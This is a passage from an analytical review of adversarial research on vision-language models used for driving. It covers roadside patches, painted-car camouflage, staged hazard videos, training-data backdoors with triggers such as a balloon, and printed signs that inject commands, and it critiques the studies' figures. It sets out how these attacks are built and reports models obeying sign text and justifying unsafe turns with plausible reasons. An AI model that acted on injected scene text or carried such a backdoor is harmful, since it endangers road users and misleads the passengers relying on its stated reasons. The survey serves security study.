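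Zeng and colleagues criticise ADvLM for its heavy computation and CAD for losing effectiveness when its attack is transferred from CLIP to the target model. Their own method generates each image in one pass, while comparable generative attacks need many. Each round therefore takes less computation, but the attacker still has to repeat the rounds to optimise the changes for a frame.

Zeng and colleagues say the attacker needs to know only that the target contains a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. But computing the attack also requires gradients from the Transformer that processes the images, although not from the part that plans the path. Knowing that the target contains a Transformer is therefore enough only when the attacker computes the image on one model and uses it against another. Zeng and colleagues report that the attack substantially degraded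 both VLAs and end-to-end systems made up of specialised modules, which also rely on Transformers. They formally define an attack as successful if the path departs from the original by more than a set distance, which includes both a swerve into oncoming traffic and an early but harmless stop.

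## Patches, painted cars and staged scenes

ADvLM, ADVEDM and the digital version of CAD alter the image after the camera has recorded it, so the attacker chooses the value of every pixel. An attacker in the street controls only the surface of an object, and that surface can look very different in the image the model receives.

Distance is the attacker's biggest problem. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) computed a 512 × 512 pixel pattern for a one-square-metre advertising panel on a bus shelter. When the car is 10 metres from the pedestrian crossing, the panel fills 5 to 7% of the camera image's width. Dolphins works with images 336 pixels wide. If its software shrinks the whole frame to that width, the panel is about 17 to 24 pixels across, and roughly half that at twice the distance. At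 these sizes, only the pattern's coarse shapes and colours remain.

The panel also stands beside the road, so the camera's angle to it changes as the car approaches. Sun, shade and the camera's exposure control change its brightness. A printer cannot reproduce every colour on a screen, and it softens sharp edges. A passing bus can hide half the panel, and the edge of the frame cuts it off in the last few metres. However, the attacker does not have to keep changes within a budget ε, because conspicuous advertisements are normal on a street.

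### Optimisation over many views

An attacker can prepare for these changes by simulating them. Let θ be the pattern, T a random change of view, such as a shift or a change of brightness, and L a loss that is low when the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Instead of minimising L for one picture, the attacker minimises its average over many:

E[ L(θ, T) ] ≈ (1/K) Σₖ L(θ, Tₖ)

In each round, the software draws K random changes, applies them to the picture and averages the K losses. The attacker then adjusts the pattern to lower that average. Researchers call this expectation over transformation. Suppose one pattern has a loss of 0.2 in a single view and 1.0 in four others, while another has a loss of 0.6 in all five. An attacker who optimised for the single view would choose the first pattern, but one who optimised over all five would choose the second, because its average loss is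 0.6 and the first pattern's is 0.84.

The average covers only the changes that the attacker simulates. Fernandez and colleagues generated five versions of each picture, shifting it by up to 5 pixels in a frame 1,920 pixels wide, and varying the brightness by up to 10% and the contrast slightly. They did not simulate rotation, changes of size or obstruction. To make the pattern printable, they kept its colours within the standard range and added a small penalty for large differences between neighbouring pixels. They ran all of their tests in the CARLA simulator, so they did not check whether these precautions work with a printer and a real camera.

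### Patches beside the road

Fernandez and colleagues compared three camera-only models with public code. Dolphins produces free-text answers. Omni-L, the version of OmniDrive they used, passes image features through a small network into the language model and produces text answers that include 3D coordinates. LeapVAD first identifies critical objects, such as pedestrians and traffic lights, and then makes decisions through a fast process or, in complex situations, a slower one.

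In one scenario, the car approaches a crossing at 30 km/h while a pedestrian walks across, and the patch is on the bus shelter. The attacker wants the model to recommend accelerating, on the false grounds that the road is clear. In the other, the car travels at 85 km/h in the right-hand lane of a highway, beside a concrete barrier. A two-by-one-metre billboard patch is meant to make the model recommend a right turn, which would take the car into the barrier.

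The attacker has no access to the weights and estimates the gradient from the model's answers. Starting from random noise, the method (natural evolution strategies, or NES) draws 20 random directions εᵢ in each round. For each direction, it tries the pattern with a small step forwards and a small step backwards, and compares the losses:

∇J ≈ (1/(Nσ)) Σᵢ [ J(θ + σεᵢ) − J(θ − σεᵢ) ] εᵢ

Here N is 20 and σ is the size of the trial step. If a step forwards lowers the loss more than a step backwards, the pattern moves forwards. After 150 rounds, the search has used about 6,000 queries, according to Fernandez and colleagues. If each of the five simulated views needs its own query, the total is 30,000. At the 1.34 seconds per answer that Ma and colleagues measured for Dolphins, the search would take between two and eleven hours, which is feasible for an attacker with a downloaded copy of the model.

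Fernandez and colleagues use a single loss for three kinds of output. They embed the model's answer and the attacker's target sentence with CLIP's text encoder, and the loss is one minus the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. The attack therefore needs no special rule for coordinates or lists of objects. In describing the search, they mention queries only to Dolphins. If they reused the resulting patches on OmniDrive and LeapVAD, the figures for those two models measure transfer rather than a direct attack.

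They sampled a frame every half second while the car approached the patch and measured the share of frames in which the model recommended the unsafe action.

| | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe recommendation without attack | 3.8% | 5.1% | 6.3% |
| Under attack, crossing | 73.1% | 71.8% | 68.4% |
| Under attack, highway | 79.2% | 75.6% | 81.7% |
| Under attack, both scenarios | 76.0% | 73.5% | 75.0% |
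| Longest run of failures, highway | 7.4 frames | 6.9 frames | 7.8 frames |
| Pedestrian mentioned, before → under attack | 92.3% → 21.2% | 89.7% → 34.8% | 94.6% → 48.2% |
| Barrier mentioned, before → under attack | 88.5% → 47.9% | 91.2% → 58.3% | 87.4% → 52.1% |

The longest run of consecutive failures averaged between 6.2 and 7.8 frames across models and scenarios, or more than three seconds. Software that acts only when three to five successive answers agree would not have filtered out the error. At 85 km/h, the car travels about 12 metres between sampled frames, so seven or eight failures in a row would span most of the 80 metres over which the billboard is visible. The paper also says that the attack stopped working beyond about 30 metres, which is hard to reconcile with such long runs because only two or three highway frames would fall between 30 and 5 metres.

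The success rates are high for such a small search. A pattern of 512 × 512 colour pixels has about 786,000 values, and the search tried only 3,000 random directions. Fernandez and colleagues report no control with random noise or a garish ordinary advertisement in the same place, so it's unclear how much of the effect comes from the computed pattern and how much would occur with any large, strange object near the road. They also call the tests closed-loop, but they counted recommendations, not collisions.

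Fernandez and colleagues attribute the differences between the models to architecture. They suggest that Dolphins has a large loss of pedestrians because the layers through which its language model draws on the image pass corrupted features straight on. They credit LeapVAD's attention to critical objects with its lower failure rate at the crossing, but suspect that its memory of earlier examples makes its failures last longer. They suggest that OmniDrive's small connecting network limits how much corrupted information gets through, but also that it makes the model vulnerable at every distance. They describe OmniDrive as the most vulnerable model between 10 and 25 metres, yet its combined rate is the lowest of the three.

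The combined rates differ by 2.5 points, about the same as the reported margins, so they don't support a ranking. The models also have different encoders, language models and training data. OmniDrive has a second version, Omni-Q, which connects images and language differently. Comparing the two versions would isolate the effect of the connector much better than comparing three unrelated systems.

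The table suggests that a patch can change a model's plan without removing the hazard from its description. Under attack on the highway, OmniDrive mentioned the barrier in 58.3% of frames and recommended turning towards it in 75.6%. These shares add up to 133.9%, so the model must have done both in at least a third of the frames. The same calculation gives about a third for LeapVAD. However, Fernandez and colleagues detected mentions by searching for keywords, so a sentence such as "there is no barrier" would count as one.

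### A texture over a whole car

A flat patch can't be seen from the side or after the target car has passed it. In *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025) cover the entire surface of a car with a computed texture, so that part of the texture is visible from every direction. The painted car drives or parks in traffic, and the attack targets the model in another car that has it in view.

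A differentiable renderer lets the attacker carry gradients from the driving model back to the paint. It produces an image from a 3D model of the car, the texture and the camera's position, and tracks how each point of the texture affects each pixel. The attacker can then adjust the texture much as PGD adjusts pixels.

Kong and colleagues don't aim at a particular answer. They push the model's internal features for the painted car away from those for the same car in its normal paint. They do this in the image encoder and in the projector, the component that passes image features to the language model. For each layer l, the loss is

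L_d = Σₗ (αₗ / |Zₗ|) Σᵢ cos( Fₗ(normal)ᵢ, Fₗ(painted)ᵢ ), with i in Zₗ

F_l stands for the features and cos for their similarity. Z_l contains the features that have already moved furthest, so the attack concentrates on the places where it is having an effect. The best weights α were 0.4 for the encoder and 0.6 for the projector. A second term keeps neighbouring parts of the texture similar so that it looks smoother. Since the loss uses only image features, the texture doesn't depend on how a passenger words a question, whereas PGD's noise was nearly useless against reworded questions.

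The training set contained 6,000 images from CARLA, taken from 5 and 10 metres away, in eight compass directions and at downward camera angles of 22.5°, 45° and 67.5°. The attack often failed at 22.5°, so Kong and colleagues changed the ratio of the three angles from 1:1:1 to 3:1:1. They also cropped and enlarged images so that the texture would work at several sizes. The table shows the attack's success rates against Dolphins, including those of partial versions.

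| Attack | Planning | Prediction | Perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random texture | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pixel noise over the whole image | 4% | 2% | 8% |
| DAS, an earlier camouflage | 36% | 16% | 5% |
| RAUCA, an earlier camouflage | 14% | 40% | 18% |
| Loss on the encoder alone | 61% | 36% | 17% |
| Loss on the projector alone | 67% | 42% | 19% |
| Loss on encoder and projector | 69% | 44% | 23% |
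| With more images at 22.5° | 73% | 51% | 27% |
| With several image sizes as well | 78% | 56% | 28% |

Most of the success comes from the choice of loss, and the two adjustments for viewpoint and size add about nine points on average. The earlier camouflages target conventional object detectors, so they were at a disadvantage in this comparison. The pixel-noise result is weak evidence that paint works better than noise, because only the noise is limited in how much it can change the image.

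Painting the car with a random texture never counted as a successful attack. The patch comparison had no such control. The random texture still changed the wording of the answers considerably. On an average of three measures of similarity to the original text, where identical text scores 1, answers scored 0.60 with the random texture and 0.41 under the attack. This suggests that the success rates don't count mere rewording as success.

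The camera angles make the attack look stronger than it would be from another car. If the stated distance runs from the camera to the painted car, a camera 10 metres away is almost four metres above the car at 22.5° and more than nine metres above it at 67.5°. A camera behind a windscreen looks at other cars almost horizontally. The success rate falls as the angle gets flatter, and the view from a real car is flatter than any angle tested. Kong and colleagues report that the success rate also falls with distance, from 78% at 5 metres to 56% at 10 metres, but they don't specify which task these figures cover. A car at 50 km/h covers 10 metres in 0.7 seconds. They did not paint a real car, and they acknowledge that the attack succeeds mainly when the attacker has the target model's weights.

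### Why the plan can fail more often than perception

Dolphins planned wrongly in 78% of cases but perceived wrongly in only 28%. It answers a planning question from the image features, not from its own earlier description, so a correct description does not guarantee a correct plan. Dolphins can still report a car ahead when those features are badly damaged, but choosing between following and stopping depends on finer information about distance and movement.

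A plan also combines several facts, and one error can change it. Suppose a decision depends on five facts and the attack corrupts each independently with a probability of 28%. The chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.72⁵, or about 81%. These assumptions are too simple for a real model, but the calculation shows that the two rates are compatible. Another possible reason is that Kong and colleagues built a separate driving scenario for each task, and the planning scenario may have been easier to disrupt.

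Because of this gap, a passenger who asks the model what is ahead and gets a correct answer learns little about the manoeuvre it will choose. A check that compares the model's list of objects with a second perception system's would have the same limitation.

Kong and colleagues judge success against the model's own answer to the image with the normal car, which they give a perfect score. Their formal definition counts the attack as a success when the two answers differ. This shows what the paint changed without requiring human labels. But Zhang and colleagues gave Dolphins a score of 42.63 out of 100 before any attack, so its normal answers are often poor. If the model wrongly plans to continue past the normal car and the paint makes it brake, the attack counts as a success even though braking is safer. If it plans the same collision with and without the paint, the attack counts as a failure.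 The 78% is therefore the rate at which the texture changed the plan, and the rate at which it made the plan dangerous could be considerably lower.

### Staged danger without a hidden pattern

An attacker can also change what happens in the scene without altering any surface. *SAFEGEN* (Liu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) generates videos in which a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, such as a person in a wheelchair, moves into the path of the car. It starts with an ordinary clip from the nuScenes dataset and works backwards from the collision.

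A VLM examines the clip, along with maps of depth and of the objects in it, and selects the frame where a collision is most plausible. It describes the person, the area where they should appear and how the danger should develop. An image generator draws the person, and the software places them on the ground at the point P with the shortest time to collision:

P = arg min ( depth at P / speed of the car )

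The car's speed is the same for every candidate point, so this selects the nearest suitable piece of ground. The software then blends the person into the frame, matching light and shadows. A video generator fills in the movement between the original first frame and this altered last frame.

Liu, Jing and colleagues produced 850 videos of 81 frames each and tested Dolphins, DriveLMM-o1 and EM-VLM4AD, all of which answer questions about driving. Another VLM, acting as judge, gave each model marks out of 10 for perception (PA), error in anticipating what others will do (AE) and safety of the plan (PC). The total is

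JOS = 0.2 · (10 − PA) + 0.3 · AE + 0.5 · (10 − PC)

A higher total means the driving model performed worse, and the plan accounts for half of the total. Under *SAFEGEN*, the totals were 9.03 for Dolphins, 7.96 for DriveLMM-o1 and 9.61 for EM-VLM4AD. The paper's headline improvement of 24.25% is relative to the average of four other methods of generating dangerous scenes. The strongest of these methods for each model reached 7.59, 7.41 and 9.32 respectively, so the margin is much narrower for DriveLMM-o1 and EM-VLM4AD.

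Whether such a scene is an attack depends on whether it changes what the car should do. A patch on a bus shelter doesn't change this, because the car should still brake for the pedestrian. The pedestrian in a *SAFEGEN* video does, because they are the reason to brake. The scene contains nothing false, the pedestrian could be a stranger in a hurry, and the generator doesn't use the gradients or answers of the driving models. These are hard driving cases found through an adversarial search, and they would become an attack only if someone staged them on purpose. The staged scene would also endanger human drivers.

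The published measurements support this reading. The time to collision is mostly 2.5 to 3 seconds in the original clips but falls below 0.5 seconds in the generated ones, where the car would have to brake at 15 to 20 m/s². An ordinary car on a dry road manages roughly 10 m/s² at best. A driver who slowed down at the first sign of the pedestrian might still avoid the collision, but Liu, Jing and colleagues did not measure how often drivers could. In a simulator, they showed 30 licensed drivers 10 dangerous scenes among 40 ordinary ones, and the drivers rated *SAFEGEN* above the ScenGE method for both realism and threat.

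The paper also gives no scores for the models on the original, harmless clips. EM-VLM4AD scored at least 8.00 under every method, even the mildest, so it may answer badly whatever the scene contains. The totals were much lower when the researchers put the danger in the first frame and let the video end safely, or left the ending open, and many of those clips contained no collision. The score therefore rises with the severity of the situation, as one would expect of a hard driving test.

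After fine-tuning on the videos, Dolphins correctly answered 54.7% of selected questions about accidents on a separate benchmark, up from 38.8%. The questions covered the cause, type and prevention of accidents, so they tested understanding rather than driving. Evaluators can use *SAFEGEN* to find situations a model handles badly, but they should report these failures separately from failures under attack. Otherwise a model might appear vulnerable to attack when it has only had too little training on scenes where people step into the road.

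### Backdoors with everyday triggers

In a backdoor attack, the attacker alters the model in advance so that an ordinary object can later trigger harmful behavior. In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) present BadVLMDriver as the first such attack on driving VLMs that works with physical objects. In their example, a model behaves normally until a child with a red balloon comes into view, and then recommends sudden acceleration.

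They assume that the attacker supplies the model to a carmaker and so controls its training. An image editor adds the trigger object to ordinary road images. The original model looks at each edited image and describes a safe action, and a separate language model rewrites the answer so that the dangerous action replaces the safe one. The explanation still fits the scene. Each poisoned example has a harmless partner, consisting of the same image without the object and the model's original answer. Training minimises

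−α · Σ log p(dangerous answer | image with trigger) − (1 − α) · Σ log p(normal answer | image without trigger)

The weight α balances the backdoor against normal behaviour. Ni and colleagues used 3,000 examples of each kind. The examples in each pair differ in little besides the balloon, so the model learns to react to it. The researchers also tested two variants with a football as the trigger, and neither would have worked as a hidden backdoor. When they left out the harmless partners, the model recommended the dangerous action for every image, with or without the football. When they used one fixed dangerous sentence instead of rewritten answers, it did so for 65 to 83% of images without the football.

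A backdoor attack on two general VLMs, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, used five triggers: a traffic cone, a balloon, a football, a rose and a fire hydrant. On edited nuScenes images, the trigger produced the intended action, sudden braking or sudden acceleration, in 57 to 89.5% of cases. On 100 real photographs of people with balloons, the backdoored LLaVA-1.5 recommended sudden acceleration in 92% of cases, so the association it had learned from edited images carried over to real balloons. The attack failed in some cluttered scenes, such as one with many bicycles.

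A backdoor also has to stay hidden, and even a low rate of false alarms could expose it on the road. On nuScenes images without a balloon, LLaVA-1.5 recommended sudden acceleration 1.1% of the time. A car that made two decisions a second would do so about every 45 seconds if the errors were evenly spread, and a test driver would notice. MiniGPT-4 had no such false alarms with the balloon trigger, and the attack still succeeded on 78.7% of edited images. Standard tests of visual question answering would not reveal the backdoor, since LLaVA-1.5's scores changed by less than half a point. Further training on 3,000 clean examples brought the success rate of the football trigger close to zero. Ni and colleagues consider this too expensive for a company that buys its models from others, though 3,000 examples is a small set for a carmaker.

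BadVLMDriver showed that a physical object can act as the trigger, but it used still images and models not trained to drive. Later attacks were tested on models trained on driving questions, but with weaker evidence that they work in the physical world.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, try to delay a model's responses by using a faint reflection as a trigger. They overlay objects such as a bicycle or a bus on DriveLM's front-camera images, at 10 to 30% strength, and put a long irrelevant passage before the correct answer. When the backdoored model sees a reflection, it produces the passage first. A motorbike reflection increased the average length of one model's answers from 177 words to 229. Longer answers would delay planning in a system that waits for the text before it plans, as Alpamayo does with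 its written reasoning. Liu, Wang and colleagues measured the length of the answers but not the delay.

The success rate depended heavily on how much of the training data was poisoned. It was below 3% with 5% of the images poisoned, 0 to 46% with 10%, depending on the model, the object and the passage, and 61 to 71% with 20%. An outsider who slips examples into a public dataset could hardly alter a fifth of it unnoticed. The reflections were digital overlays, and real reflections would change with the light and the car's movement.

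*Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines graffiti on a wall with a question in an unexpected language, such as Chinese for a model trained on English driving questions. The paper calls its target DriveVLM, but the source it cites for that model describes EM-VLM4AD. With 2.5 to 10% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded in 86.67% of cases on average for the smaller version and 90% for the larger one.

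Their own comparison shows that the attack's success comes mostly from the change of language. Graffiti alone succeeded in 30% and 11.67% of cases, and the change of language alone in 85% and 95%. An attacker who can paint graffiti but can't influence the passenger's question would therefore achieve little. Every success rate for an individual setting is a multiple of 5%, which suggests about 20 test cases each. The averages of 90% and 95% each cover three settings, so the difference between them could be as little as three cases out of 60. The false-positive rate, at or near zero, refers to clean inputs, so it doesn't show how the model would treat a Chinese-speaking passenger on a street without graffiti. Wang, Liang and colleagues also inserted the graffiti with an image generator instead of painting real walls.

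A manoeuvre can also trigger a backdoor. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) attacks a driving agent trained by reinforcement learning, not a VLM, and one of its triggers is two cars overtaking the agent at the same time. At first, a single overtaking car also set off the backdoor. The researchers fixed this by adding examples of similar manoeuvres with correct driving, much as Ni and colleagues paired each street scene containing a balloon with the same scene without it.

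*BadDreamer* (2026) puts the backdoor in a different component, a video model that predicts how the scene will develop. In a small share of the model's training clips, a delivery rider in yellow appears in the opening frames but is missing from the later frames the model learns to predict. When such a rider appears on the road, the model predicts an empty lane, and a separate planner chooses waypoints based on that prediction. The attacker doesn't alter the planner or its training data, so a carmaker that inspected only that data would find nothing wrong.

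## Written words in the street that the model obeys

A driving VLM can react to words on a wall even if nobody has trained a backdoor into it, because it has to read in order to drive. Road signs, lane markings and a road worker's handheld board all contain text that should change the plan. An attacker can therefore attempt visual prompt injection without gradients, invisible noise or access to the car.

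Chung, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Transferable Attacks Against Vision-LLMs in Autonomous Driving with Typography*, attribute the weakness to training, in which a VLM learns to predict the next token from earlier ones, whether those came from the image or the question. The model may therefore represent words in the picture much like typed words, and they may influence its answer more than the objects around them. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because Chung and colleagues did not examine the model's internal representations.

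The software around the model separates the operator's instructions from text in the robot's surroundings. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) distinguishes these as an instruction channel and a data channel. But the language model receives both, and the pixels of a sign don't show who wrote it or whether that person has any authority.

A small experiment suggests that models respond to what such text means. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, gave four commercial models the name Nova and asked them to count the traffic lights in an image that also contained a written instruction to give a different answer. When the instruction was addressed to nobody in particular, ChatGPT and Claude obeyed it, while Doubao and Gemini did not. All four ignored it when it was addressed to Bob and obeyed it when it was addressed to Nova.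 The versions differed by only a few words, so visual clutter can't explain the result.

### Labels and commands

Text in a scene can mislead a model by mislabelling an object or by giving an order. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) makes this distinction for a robot arm that sorts food into baskets. Some of its 20 attacks look like ordinary labels, such as one that marks a basket as the usual place for fruit. Others directly contradict the operator's command.

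A false label, such as the word "police" on a private car, causes the model to misidentify an object and plan wrongly as a result. A command such as "turn left" can affect planning even if the model identifies every object correctly. A second perception system could detect that the private car is not a police car, but this check would not work on a command, which contains no false claim about an object.

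The 2024 typographic attacks, which put text into an image to mislead the model, mostly used false statements. Chung and colleagues gave a language model a question about a traffic scene, along with the correct answer, and asked for a wrong answer of at most ten words. For a scene with ten cars, the language model might write that there are 15. Software then painted the text into the image, either on the background, such as a building, or on something in traffic, such as a vehicle.

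They tested four general-purpose VLMs (LLaVA, Qwen-VL, VILA and Imp) on 1,000 questions about real traffic scenes and more than 300 about simulated ones. Under attack, 32 to 52% of answers about the real scenes exactly matched the answers the models gave without it. Only 17 to 35% matched for counting questions about the simulated scenes, where the answers are numbers and easier to change than longer explanations.

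The attack became much stronger when the image contained false answers to several questions at once. In a separate counting test, 39 to 49% of the model's answers were still correct when the image contained one false answer, but only 1 to 4% were when it contained several. It's not obvious why false answers to other questions would make counting less accurate. The published comparisons include no harmless text of the same length, so some of the drop may come from the amount of text.

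Chung and colleagues also tried to make the text more forceful by adding a word that presented it as the answer. In the counting test, this weakened the combined attack on all four models, but it strengthened the attack on all four when they also placed text on individual objects. These mixed results don't establish that a commanding tone helps.

This method requires the attacker to know the question in advance, which is unlikely when a passenger asks it but possible when the prompt is fixed. The text was also digital, although some images imitated writing on real signs and vehicles. In some of these examples, the models recommended dangerous manoeuvres. In one, Qwen-VL gave potentially fatal advice, then reconsidered when its reasoning addressed the dangers.

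### CHAI: searching for a sign that works

*CHAI* ("command hijacking against embodied AI"), by Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), uses signs meant to change what a vehicle decides to do. A written order alone was unreliable. GPT-4o still stopped for pedestrians when someone held up a sign telling the car to go on. A second wording also failed at first, but it worked after a slight change of colours.

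CHAI therefore searches for a sign's wording and appearance together. First, an attacking language model receives a description of the task and the target model's own prompt, and proposes a short phrase. Software renders the phrase as a sign in several images and records whether the target makes the decision the attacker wants. The result goes back to the attacking model, which proposes another phrase, and the process repeats until there is a list of about ten.

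The second stage tries combinations of phrase, letter colour and, in most tasks, background colour. It starts with random combinations, keeps the best, and makes similar ones more likely in the next round. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker looks for the combination π that maximises

Σᵢ 1[ f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = yᵢ ]

Here g adds the sign to image Iᵢ, p is the target's prompt, f is its decision and yᵢ is the decision the attacker wants. The bracket equals 1 for each image where the two decisions match. One sign has to work on all the images, as a patch has to work across many views. In the drone task below, signs made for a single image succeeded 84% of the time on that image but only 48% on new images, while a shared sign succeeded about 72% of the time on both the images it was made for and new ones.

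To run the search, the attacker needs to know the target's prompt and be able to query the same model, but does not need its weights. Meeting these requirements is easier with a public model than with one that a carmaker keeps private.

Burbano and colleagues tested signs in three tasks. For driving, they gave the model recorded nuScenes images with DriveLM's questions and asked for a manoeuvre, and the sign was a command. For emergency landing, a drone had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one, and the sign falsely described a roof as safe. For tracking, drone software called CloudTrack searched for a police car, and the attacker used a false label to try to pass off a private car as the target.

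The models were GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, both general-purpose VLMs, so the paper's "DriveLM" results don't apply to DriveLM-Agent or any other model trained for driving. The table shows how often the models made the decision the attacker wanted.

| Task and model | No sign, new images | CHAI, images used in the search | CHAI, new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.8% | 81.9% |
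| Driving, InternVL | 33.1% | 54.7% | 51.3% |
| Landing, GPT-4o | 0% | 72.8% | 71.4% |
| Landing, InternVL | 21.9% | 66.4% | 52.2% |
| Tracking, GPT-4o | 0% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| Tracking, InternVL | 15.0% | 92.5% | 66.5% |

The paper's introduction gives a rate of up to 95.5% for tracking, but the highest rate in its results is 92.5%. The effect on GPT-4o is large in every task. For InternVL in the driving task, the sign added about 18 points on new images, but both rates have a margin of error of 15 to 16 points, so that result is weak. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o is more vulnerable because it reads better.

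The signs often worked even in plain colours. When the goal was to make GPT-4o drive on, phrases from the list succeeded in 66% of cases in colours such as black and white, compared with 84% after the full search. Adjusting the sign with gradients from InternVL's weights brought essentially no improvement. The researchers also computed a conventional adversarial patch for the landing task, which covered 5.5% of the image and fooled another model, LLaVA, only 10% of the time.

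### A correct list of pedestrians and a dangerous turn

In one driving scene, people are walking across a pedestrian crossing, and GPT-4o decides to brake because of the traffic signal and the risk of a collision. With a CHAI sign in view, it still identifies the pedestrians, the other vehicles and the signals, but it decides to turn left, which is unsafe because people are still crossing.

The model's stated reasoning attributes the turn to the traffic signal and the road markings. The model seems to have treated a stranger's sign as an official one. A passenger who read this explanation would find the pedestrians in the scene description and an apparently lawful reason for the turn, but nothing to suggest an attack. Burbano and colleagues present this as an example and don't report how often the description still included the pedestrians when the plan failed.

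They also tried signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English, and the model chose to turn left in each example. The attack can therefore work in other languages, but these tests give no success rates to compare with English.

### Printed signs and a robotic car

For the hardware trial, Burbano and colleagues printed the signs and placed them in front of a small robotic vehicle with a camera. A second robot blocked its path, so the correct decision was to stop. They varied the lighting and the positions of the obstacle and the sign.

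| Position of the sign | GPT-4o chose to proceed | InternVL chose to proceed |
|---|---|---|
| No sign | 4.3% | 17.4% |
| On the blocking robot | 87.8% | 54.3% |
| Beside the route | 92.5% | 42.1% |

GPT-4o's output identified the obstacle and stated that moving forward could cause a collision, but then cited the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe. As in the crossing example, the model had the information it needed to stop.

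Burbano and colleagues describe the setting as closed-loop, but they calculated these rates from photographs taken under different conditions, so the rates measure decisions rather than collisions. For the runs without an attack, they removed the objects holding the signs. A blank sign or one with harmless words would have been a better control, particularly for InternVL, which wrongly chose to proceed fairly often even without a sign.

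The closed-loop evidence comes from a simulated drone, which landed on the safe roof every time without the attack. When the sign was on the hazardous roof, the drone landed there in 92% of runs.

Ling and colleagues ran a separate trial with a ground vehicle and reported attack success rates of 80 to 98% for six general-purpose models on navigation tasks. They counted an attack as successful if the response contained a particular word from the sign, so a model that quoted the sign in order to reject it would count as having obeyed.

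### "Road Closed" and "Turn right"

Ignoring all text would protect the car from these signs but make it drive past a real "Road Closed" sign, while obeying all text would make it follow an advertisement with the words "Turn right". *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem trust boundary confusion. In security, a trust boundary separates inputs that a system may act on from inputs it must treat with suspicion, and street signs can belong on either side.

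Whether a model should obey written words depends partly on where they appear. Chang and colleagues imagine the same order to turn right in three places. It is helpful at a roadblock, irrelevant to the journey on a parking sign, and dangerous near a cliff. They define text as helpful if following it satisfies the safety constraints, even when it overrides the user's instruction, and as misleading if following it makes the car depart from that instruction or break a safety constraint.

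As written, the definitions of "helpful" and "misleading" overlap. A "Road Closed" sign fits both because it makes the car depart from the instruction to drive ahead. Chang and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests by checking the examples by hand, but a car needs another way to decide whether the road is really closed.

Most of the test set has nothing to do with driving. One part asks models to plan edits to photographs, and another asks them to plan household tasks for a robot. The first uses 250 of 2,500 possible combinations of image, user instruction and added text, and the second uses 100 of 400. Some of the added text is helpful, such as copyright warnings and a notice about wet paint, and some is misleading, meant to replace the user's task or cause a harmful action.

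The table shows both kinds of error for the seven unprotected models. The figures appear to come from the image-editing part, because they match other results for that part. The right-hand column is 100% minus the published rate of following helpful text.

| Model | Followed misleading text | Failed to follow helpful text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 96.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% | 54.7% |
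| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% | 90.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.5% | 98.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 3.0% | 95.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 0.0% | 97.0% |

Chang and colleagues use "fail-open" for following misleading text and "fail-closed" for ignoring helpful text. The second term can be confusing because engineers often use it for a system that stops safely, whereas here it would describe a car that drives into a closed road.

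Most models could read the text well when asked to, so poor reading does not explain the right-hand column. They tended to follow the user's typed instruction and leave the text in the image out of their plans. GPT-5 read well but almost never acted on what it read. Chang and colleagues write that most models are more easily misled than helped, especially in the household tasks, but the table shows the reverse for six of the seven models. The exact rates are also uncertain, since another of their tables lists GPT-4o's failure rate on helpful text as about 44% instead of 35%.

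GPT-4o followed misleading text in 8% of cases in Chang and colleagues' test but obeyed CHAI's driving signs in 82%. The difference probably comes more from the tests than from the model. For CHAI, Burbano and colleagues asked what the vehicle should do and searched for signs that worked. Chang and colleagues gave the model a specific task and put a line of ordinary text in the corner of the image. A car with a fixed route might therefore resist a false sign better than CHAI's results suggest, but it might also be more likely to ignore a real one.

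Making text more urgent can also make a model follow it more often, whether the text is helpful or misleading. When Chang and colleagues added a warning, the rate at which GPT-4o followed helpful text rose from 56% to 65%, and the rate for misleading text rose from 8% to 19%. Telling the model to disregard its instructions and claiming that its task was finished raised the misleading rate to 29%. Adding warnings and symbols to that combination reduced the rate to 5%, perhaps because the important words got lost in the longer text.

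The driving evidence consists of two edited street scenes. In one, the user tells an unprotected model to drive ahead, but it turns right because of a billboard. In the other, the unprotected model continues past a "Road Closed" sign. The proposed protective framework, which reads and judges the text before planning, handled both scenes correctly. The two scenes show that a driving model can make these errors, but not how often it would.

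### Bystanders, maps and traffic rules

People can usually read a sign that a model can read, so a bystander might report it or take it down. None of the studies with driving scenes tested whether bystanders would notice. Ling and colleagues came closest by asking ten volunteers to rate the legibility of the text from 1 to 5.

When the object carrying the text covered 5% of the image, the volunteers' rating was 4. In the simulated city, GPT-4o obeyed text of this size in 84% of cases, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. At 3% of the image, the rating fell to 2 and GPT-4o obeyed in only 8% of cases, though in indoor scenes it obeyed in 38%. There may therefore be a narrow range of sizes at which a model obeys text that people find hard to read, but most successful signs were easily legible.

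These sizes are hard for a roadside sign to reach. The one-square-metre bus-shelter panel in Fernandez and colleagues' patch experiment filled 5 to 7% of the image's width at 10 metres, which is less than 1% of the area of a usual 16:9 frame. A full sentence on such a panel would probably be too small to work, though two or three words in large letters might still be readable. Success rates also varied with position in the image in *Devil in the Lens* (2026), which tested 12 models on more than 200 photographs from smart glasses.

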